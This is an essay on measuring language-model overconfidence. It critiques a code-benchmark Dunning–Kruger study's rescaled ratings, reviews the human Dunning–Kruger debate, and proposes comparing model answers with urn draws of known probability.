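The researchers made multiple-choice questions from CodeNet, a large collection of programs, to test code generation, understanding, syntax and repair. The set has 29,321 questions, including 1,000 for each of 25 languages, such as Python, Rust and COBOL, but only 145 for Racket and 90 for Ceylon. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and Phi-4.

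The study measures a model's actual performance by its accuracy. It measures perceived performance in three ways, using stated confidence, Elo ratings and TrueSkill ratings. Both kinds of rating come from confidence comparisons and are rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Overconfidence is perceived performance minus actual performance.

In the comparison prompt, a model sees two questions but not the answers it gave, and must choose the one it is more confident in answering. It names its choice before giving reasons, so the choice reflects how hard the questions look. GPT-4o's rankings were noticeably worse when Shrivastava and colleagues hid its answers, although they also changed the wording of the question.

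Weaker models looked more overconfident than stronger ones, and models in general looked more overconfident in rare languages than in common ones. The stronger models looked underconfident on the comparison measure. The pattern is less apparent in very small models such as Mistral and Phi-3, which perform poorly overall and generally overestimate their accuracy. A fixed level of confidence could explain this exception too. If a model's accuracy is low in every language, the gap between a fixed confidence and its accuracy will be similar across languages.

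### Which questions the models compared

The study's appendix first refers to comparisons for "every pair of questions", but then says that the researchers sampled five questions at random, which seems to mean that they drew five others to pair with each question. Only the second method is practical, since there are about 430 million possible pairs, while drawing five for each question requires about 147,000 comparisons from each model. Each question would then appear in about ten comparisons, a third as many as in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

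The appendix doesn't specify whether the opponents came from the same programming language. If the researchers drew them from the whole set, about 97% of the pairs would join two different languages. If they drew opponents only from the same language, each model's comparisons would form 37 separate graphs, and its choices wouldn't show which language it was surer of.

The appendix also doesn't specify which questions were used for rescaling. The formula subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, but the lowest and highest scores could come from the questions in one language or from all the questions a model answered. Either way, the same objection applies to comparisons between models. Even pooling the scores of all six models wouldn't help, because each model's Elo ratings would still average 1000.

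### What rescaling alone can produce

Rescaled Elo ratings average about 50 unless their distribution is skewed. Subtracting accuracy from that average makes a model that is right 30% of the time look overconfident by 20 points, and one that is right 80% of the time look underconfident by 30. The study reports this pattern across models, including the apparent underconfidence of the strongest, but choosing between the questions at random would also produce it.

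A strong model might find most questions about equally easy and a few very hard. Its ratings would then be lopsided, which would raise its average score. But the pattern would disappear only if average scores rose point for point with accuracy, and nothing in Elo or TrueSkill makes them do that.

The findings about languages within one model depend on how the researchers rescaled the ratings. If they rescaled each language separately, every language would average about 50, and those with lower accuracy would automatically look more overconfident. If they paired questions across languages and rescaled all the ratings together, the ratings could show, for example, that a model was surer of Python than of Racket. A language with 1,000 questions would appear in about 10,000 comparisons, enough to average out most of the noise in single choices.

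Subtracting accuracy can still give misleading results. Suppose a model is right on 60% of Python questions and 40% of Racket questions, and its average Elo ratings are 1100 for Python and 900 for Racket. The table shows what happens if the highest rating in the whole set rises from 1400 to 1800 while the lowest stays at 600.

| Highest rating in the set | Python score | Racket score | Python minus accuracy | Racket minus accuracy |
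|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 62.5 | 37.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1800 | 41.7 | 25.0 | −18.3 | −15.0 |

In the first row, the model looks more overconfident in Python. In the second, a single question makes it look more overconfident in Racket instead, although its accuracy and average rating in both languages are the same. Large sets make this problem worse because they tend to contain more extreme ratings, which bring the language averages closer together. Accuracy then varies more between languages than the scores do, so the languages with the lowest accuracy look the most overconfident.

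The most reliable evidence of overconfidence would be a model that is surer of its Racket answers than its Python answers despite being less accurate in Racket, because stretching a common scale could not reverse the order. The researchers could also test the reported pattern without new data by picking the winner of each comparison at random and repeating the whole calculation. Any overconfidence that appeared then would come from the method.

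### The correlation tables

The study's tables don't measure overconfidence as the study defines it. They correlate actual performance with stated confidence minus relative confidence, where relative confidence means the rescaled rating. Accuracy cancels out of this difference:

stated − relative = (stated − accuracy) − (relative − accuracy)

The result is the gap between two measures of overconfidence. It can change even if neither the model's insight nor its relative overconfidence gets worse. The next table gives two invented cases, each with a common language and a rare one. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

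| Case | Language | Accuracy | Stated | Relative | Stated − relative | Relative − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow accuracy | Common | 80 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| | Rare | 40 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Ratings stay level | Common | 80 | 90 | 50 | 40 | −30 |
| | Rare | 40 | 90 | 50 | 40 | +10 |

In the first case, the tabulated difference rises sharply as accuracy falls, even though the ratings match accuracy perfectly. In the second, the difference doesn't change, even though the model looks more overconfident in the rare language by both definitions. A correlation between this difference and accuracy therefore can't establish the Dunning–Kruger effect. One advantage of using the difference is that accuracy no longer appears on both sides of the correlation.

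The rows for languages and for models are also identical. A correlation across 37 languages and one across six models would almost never match in every figure, and the reported p-value is consistent with 37 data points. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. A correlation of 0.8, for example, has a p-value of about 0.06 with six data points but less than one in a million with 37.

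Someone most likely copied the row for languages into the row for models. If so, the tables contain no valid test of the effect between models. Microsoft's page for the paper lists only the preprint, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

### The dispute over the effect in people

Psychologists have argued for two decades over whether the original pattern shows a lack of insight or follows from the way researchers calculate it. Suppose perceived performance rises by b points, on average, for each extra point of actual performance. Overconfidence then changes by

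b − 1

points, so it falls with skill whenever b is less than 1. Rescaled ratings that average 50 for every model have b = 0. In people, b is usually between 0 and 1, and the dispute is about why.

One reason is that bad luck on a test can both put someone in the bottom group and make their self-estimate look too high. This is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. It is strongest when researchers use the same test score to sort people by skill and to calculate their errors. Another reason is that people estimate their ability vaguely and tend towards an optimistic default such as "above average", which is far too high for a poor performer but nearly right for a good one.

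The limits of the scale also affect how overconfident people appear. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their statistics grade halfway through an exam. A student who normally scores 97 out of 100 has little room to guess too high, and a very weak student has little room to guess too low. A statistical model with these limits reproduced the Dunning–Kruger curve almost perfectly without assuming that weaker students had less insight.

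Magnus and Peresetsky also explain why a strong correlation between estimates and scores doesn't prevent the effect. The slope b equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the estimates and divided by the spread of the scores. If estimates are perfectly correlated with scores but spread only half as widely, b is 0.5. The code study cites their article, whose point applies to language averages that rescaling has squeezed together.

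In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 people solve visual logic puzzles to separate insight from the arithmetic. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to measure performance and confidence, with participants rating their confidence after each answer. Poor performers were less confident than good ones. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well, but only because they had less information about the puzzles. They used that information as efficiently as good performers did. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared in participants' overall self-estimates, and differences in performance accounted for nearly all of it.

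Before that study appeared, Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, had defended the effect against a magazine article by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, two of the researchers behind the puzzle study. He argued that the effect survives when researchers measure skill separately or correct for noise in the scores. In one study he cites, researchers sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, and the effect on a new exam shrank but didn't disappear. He also cites *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, in which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the original tests with about 4,000 people each. They compared two explanations, both of which assume that people combine a prior belief about their ability with evidence from the test. The explanation that fitted the data better also assumes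 that poor performers are more likely to misjudge whether each answer is right.

McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that the second version fits slightly better, but note that the two look the same when plotted by quarters of the ability range. They also point out that regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures, so using separate tests reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

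Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gave 383 undergraduates an English test and found that low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. But in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, people who did worse on a knowledge test were less confident throughout. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes an analysis that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions and finds that the most able people are the most overconfident.

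Chance is a smaller problem for the code models, because they answered so many questions. The standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.3 percentage points over the whole set and 1.6 points for a language with 1,000 questions. It reaches about 5 points for Ceylon, so chance could make the models look more overconfident than they are in some rare languages. Measuring accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other would fix this, but it wouldn't fix a measure of confidence that barely changes as accuracy falls.

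### What the stated confidence supports

The results based on stated confidence don't depend on rescaling. Stated confidence and accuracy are on the same scale, so if a model reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, the figure it reports is a real overestimate. If the gap is larger for weaker models and rarer languages, stated confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy does. This is plausible, since Sun and colleagues found the same pattern across models on reasoning problems, and harder questions usually produce larger gaps.

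Weaker models could be more overconfident without being worse at noticing their own errors. A model that wrote "90%" after every answer would be overconfident by 10 points in a language where it was right 80% of the time and by 50 points where it was right 40% of the time. Its stated confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either language. The dual-burden explanation predicts a difference in discrimination, so testing it requires an AUROC for each model and language.

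Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, compared four newer models to look for the effect, using only the models' stated confidence. Each model answered 6,000 questions on general knowledge, science and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | 0.01 |
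| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | 0.10 |

Ghosh and Panday conclude that poor performers are more overconfident, but that conclusion depends mainly on Kimi K2, whose measured accuracy is doubtful. It was marked right on only 6.6% of HellaSwag questions, which have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The scoring therefore probably failed to recognize many of its answers. Among the other three models, the most accurate has a larger gap than the second most accurate.

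Some of the confidence figures must be wrong too. The paper reports a mean confidence of 99.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard deviation of 16.1, but on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't be above about 7 with a mean that high. The standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 is also impossible with a mean of 86.

The last column of the table is closer to a test of the dual-burden explanation, but does not support it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, yet its confidence barely correlated with whether its answers were right. However, when a model states nearly the same confidence every time, there is little variation to correlate, so the low value may reflect how the model reports confidence more than how well it recognizes its errors.

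## Adding events of known probability

Comparing answers with each other only ranks them, but comparing an answer with an event of known probability can put bounds on the model's confidence in it. Researchers could show a model a question with its answer and ask whether it is more confident that the answer is correct or that a ball drawn at random from an urn with k winning balls out of ten will be a winner. By varying k, they can find where the choice switches. If the model picks its answer over an urn with six winning balls but picks the urn when it has seven, its implied confidence is between 60% and 70%. Researchers can average these estimates over many questions and compare the result with the share of answers that are correct.

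People can use the same comparison, called the equivalent bet test, to put a number on their own beliefs. The essay *how the equivalent bet test actually works* mentions versions with a spinning dial and a bag of marbles. Economists build the idea into payments, as Sun and colleagues did for the human participants in their study of overconfidence. A participant reports confidence c in an answer, and the researchers draw a random number X between 0 and 1. If X is below c, the participant wins $5 if the answer is correct. Otherwise the participant wins $5 with probability X. For someone whose real confidence is p, the chance of winning is

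p × c + (1 − c²) / 2

The expected payoff is highest when the reported probability c equals the believed probability p, so honest reporting is the best strategy. A language model has no clear stake in the money, but it can still choose which of two outcomes it is surer of.

### From switching points to an overconfidence figure

Suppose researchers compare each answer in the five-question example with urns that have one to nine winning balls.

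| Question | Model's answer | Picks its answer up to | Picks the urn from | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 9 balls | – | 90–100% |
| B | Right | 8 balls | 9 balls | 80–90% |
| C | Wrong | 8 balls | 9 balls | 80–90% |
| D | Right | 8 balls | 9 balls | 80–90% |
| E | Wrong | 6 balls | 7 balls | 60–70% |

Using the middle of each range, we get a mean confidence of (95 + 3 × 85 + 65) / 5 = 83%. Accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 23 points. The gap is between 18 and 28 points wherever the confidences lie within their ranges. The rescaled log-ratings made the same model look underconfident by 10 points. But five answers are too few for a firm conclusion, since a calibrated model with these confidences would get three or fewer right about 20% of the time.

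In the preference graph, each urn becomes an extra node:

A → urn 9 → B, C, D → urn 8 → urn 7 → E → urn 6

Researchers can draw the arrows between urns without querying the model, because eight winning balls are better than seven. B, C and D still form a cycle, but all three lie between urns 8 and 9, so the model's confidence in them differs by at most ten points. Researchers can also connect separate graphs by comparing law answers and algebra answers with the same urns, which puts both sets on one scale without comparing them directly.

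Including urns in the Bradley–Terry ratings can also determine a and b in the formula confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × θ))), where θ is the log-rating. Comparisons between questions alone leave both values open. Suppose the fitted log-ratings are −1 for an urn with five winning balls out of ten and 1 for an urn with nine. Then a = b = 1.1, and a question with a log-rating of 0 has an implied confidence of 75%. Urns with other numbers of winning balls would show whether the formula fits.

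Choices near the switching point will vary, so researchers should repeat them and find the point where the model picks each option half the time. If it picks the urn in 40% of trials with seven winning balls out of ten and 80% with eight, a straight line between the two results reaches 50% at 7.25 balls, which puts the model's confidence at 72.5%. Ten balls are too few to distinguish 91% confidence from 99%, which matters because models' stated confidence is often in that range. An urn with 100 balls solves this. If the choices did not vary, seven comparisons would place an answer within one percentage point.

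### The theory of comparative probability

The idea that comparisons can determine numbers comes from the theory of comparative probability, which studies when judgments such as "E is at least as likely as F" agree with a set of probabilities. Elliott cites a line of work that includes Bruno de Finetti in 1931, Bernard Koopman in 1940 and Leonard Savage in 1954. De Finetti's conditions were roughly these:

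- Of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other, and the comparisons are transitive.
- No event is less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
- Adding the same outcome to two events that both exclude it doesn't change which is more likely.

The last condition, additivity, determines the probabilities for the urns. If a model considers all ten balls equally likely to be drawn, each must have a probability of 1/10, and the probability of drawing one of any k balls must be k/10.

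De Finetti's conditions don't guarantee that matching probabilities exist. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five basic outcomes. Even when matching probabilities exist, more than one set may fit. Savage obtained a single set by also assuming that one can divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, for example with a long series of coin flips. An urn of ten balls is a limited version of this that places each confidence within a range of ten percentage points, and more balls narrow the range.

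Savage started from preferences rather than direct judgments of likelihood. Someone who would rather receive a prize if E happens than if F happens is more confident in E. Elliott shows that preferences can also reveal ratios of confidence. A person who is indifferent between receiving one unit of value if E happens and three units if it doesn't must be three times as confident that E will happen as that it won't, so 75% confident in E.

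An urn must be fair, and the model must also believe that it is. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) requires a lottery that the agent considers fair. The lottery has n tickets, and an event of probability k/n is a win for one of the first k. The paper builds on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's test, in which an event has a probability of one half for someone who doesn't mind whether they get the better of two prizes if the event happens or if it doesn't. Researchers could similarly check whether a model is surer that ball 3 will be drawn than that ball 7 will.

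They could also check that the model switches only once as k increases, and that its choices between answers and urns fit a single ordering. It is harder to show that the choices depend only on confidence.

Language models often violate additivity in more complicated settings. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of different stock returns. In one extreme case, the probabilities for two neighboring ranges were 40.0% and 38.3%, but the probability for the combined range was 81.7% instead of 78.3%. De Finetti also showed that someone could bet against such probabilities and profit whatever happened. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents for the most consistent model and 20 cents for the least consistent. Questions about urns are much simpler because a model only has to count balls.

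### Related experiments

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model whether it is surer of its own answer or of a draw from an urn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They had models choose between a lottery with a p% chance of a prize and one whose chance was given only by a phrase, such as "likely". They varied p and took the value at which a model chose each lottery half the time as the probability it attached to the phrase. The models largely agreed on the order of the 14 phrases but attached different probabilities to them. The experiment would become the urn test if the second lottery paid out when the model's own answer was correct.

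Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a teammate instead of an urn. Models saw the teammate's record on earlier questions, then chose whether to answer each new question themselves or pass it to the teammate. A model should pass on a question when it is less confident in its own answer than in the teammate's. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but some were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models tended to answer themselves. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation between a model's choices and whether it had earlier answered correctly never exceeded 0.3, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. A teammate is a less reliable reference than an urn, because a model may expect the teammate to do worse on hard questions.

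*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had models bet on whether other models would answer correctly, which doesn't test their confidence in their own answers. The size of a bet would also be a poor substitute for a choice between an answer and an urn. In one prompt from *MIRROR* (2026), a model stakes between 1 and 10 points on its answer at even odds. With confidence p, a stake of b has an expected value of b × (2p − 1), so a model that maximizes its expected points should stake 10 at any confidence above 50%, whether 51% or 99%. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o usually picked the more common type of box but hardly changed its bets when the odds improved from 6:4 to 9:1.

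### Objections and replies

As in ordinary comparisons, a model might silently rate its answer first and then compare that number with the urn, so any bias in its stated confidence would also affect the comparison. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. It asked nine models for probabilities and decisions about outside events, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining responses together did. In similar medical tasks, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities lacked, but not much in the strongest models.

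*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models' choices can differ sharply from their stated confidence. Models often bet against their own high-confidence beliefs. They frequently failed to use a tool that guaranteed a correct answer, even when their stated confidence was near zero.

Researchers can test whether the urn comparison adds information by looking at answers with the same stated confidence. If the model switches at the same urn for every answer it rates at 95%, the comparison probably just repeats the stated confidence. The resulting overconfidence figure would be no less valid than one from stated confidence, but redundant. If the switching points differ, and answers with higher ones are right more often, the comparison shows differences in accuracy that stated confidence does not.

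Models may also treat chance differently from their own knowledge, as people do. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. Probability alone can't explain this preference, because black and white would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. *On rereading Savage* (2021) calls this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments in which a median of 59% of people showed it.

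*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found strong ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, although the model used stated odds almost without distortion. If a model treats its own answer like the urn with the unknown mixture, it will switch to the known urn at odds below its real confidence in the answer. Its implied confidence will then be too low, and an overconfident model could look calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a bias towards the model's own answers, which would have the opposite effect.

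Following Ellsberg's example, researchers can check for ambiguity aversion by also asking whether the model is surer that its answer is wrong or that the urn will produce a winning ball. The implied probabilities of being right and being wrong should total 100%. If they are 70% and 20%, the missing ten points suggest ambiguity aversion. Splitting those points equally would raise the model's confidence to 75%, but this assumes that the aversion lowers both probabilities by the same amount.

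The switching point may also change with wording or order. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when a decision was posed as a bet than when the prompt stated an equivalent threshold. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could make a model's probabilities ten times as inconsistent.

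Averaging over both orders, as in ordinary comparisons, should keep order bias from moving the switching point. Researchers can also word the question in several ways and report the range of results. If mean confidence runs from 78% to 88% across versions and accuracy is 60%, the model is overconfident in all of them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how to build matching versions from a single probability. For a threshold of 80%, for example, receiving 100 for certain has the same expected value as receiving 125 only if the event happens.

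Researchers can also test the urn method on events whose probability is known. The chance that two dice total seven or more is 58%, so a model should choose the dice over an urn with five winning balls, but choose the urn if it has six. If the model switches from the dice to the urn at a different number, the error comes from the method or from the model's understanding of dice, not from its confidence in its answers.

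### Answering or abstaining

Choices to answer or abstain can also reveal a level of confidence if the model knows what errors cost. Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one loses w and skipping earns s. A model that maximizes its expected points should answer when its confidence is above

(s + w) / (r + w)

*MIRROR* includes a prompt that gives 3 points for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for skipping, so answering has the higher expected score only if the model is more than 50% confident. Raising the penalty to 5 points would move this threshold to 75%, and raising it to 17 would move it to 90%. The penalty at which a model starts to skip a question therefore implies how confident it is in its answer.

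The calculation assumes that the model values points exactly as the scoring rule does. Yamin and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to justify for language models and note that giving a model a credible incentive is difficult.

The March 2026 abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues shows how far the implied level can be off. In one experiment, they set a threshold directly instead of using penalties. They told GPT-4o to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

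T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence using token probabilities, which they had adjusted to match accuracy on other questions. At 80% confidence, the formula gives a threshold of about 46%. If that threshold were GPT-4o's real confidence, the model would be underconfident by 34 points. They suggest instead that the model treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions.

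This caution differs between models and prompts. The multiplier was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Although abstention is good evidence that a model uses its confidence, it is a poor measure of how high that confidence is. Comparing a question with a draw from an urn avoids part of this problem because both options can fail, which leaves a cautious model no safe choice.

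### Questions with measured success rates

Researchers could also use other questions as events of known probability. If a model answers a question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts, they might treat that question as a 70% event and assume that the model is more than 70% confident in any answer it is surer of.

A reference question that the model gets right 70% of the time can represent 70% confidence only if the model's confidence in its answer is also 70%, which researchers can't assume. A model whose confidence matched its success rate on every question would already be calibrated, which is what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model's confidence is 20 percentage points too high on every answer. It is 90% confident on a reference question that it gets right 70% of the time, and equally confident in a new answer that also has a 70% chance of being right. The comparison is a tie, so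 the test assigns the new answer an implied confidence of 70% and misses the overconfidence.

Ackerman's results suggest that models often misjudge which kinds of questions they do well on. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

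Researchers could instead tell the model that it got the reference question right in 70 of 100 attempts. The question would then work like an urn with seven winning balls out of ten, if the model relies on this record more than on its own impression of the question. Both options would also concern the model's own knowledge, which might reduce the effect of ambiguity aversion. Without the record, reference questions can show only whether a model is too confident in some answers relative to others.
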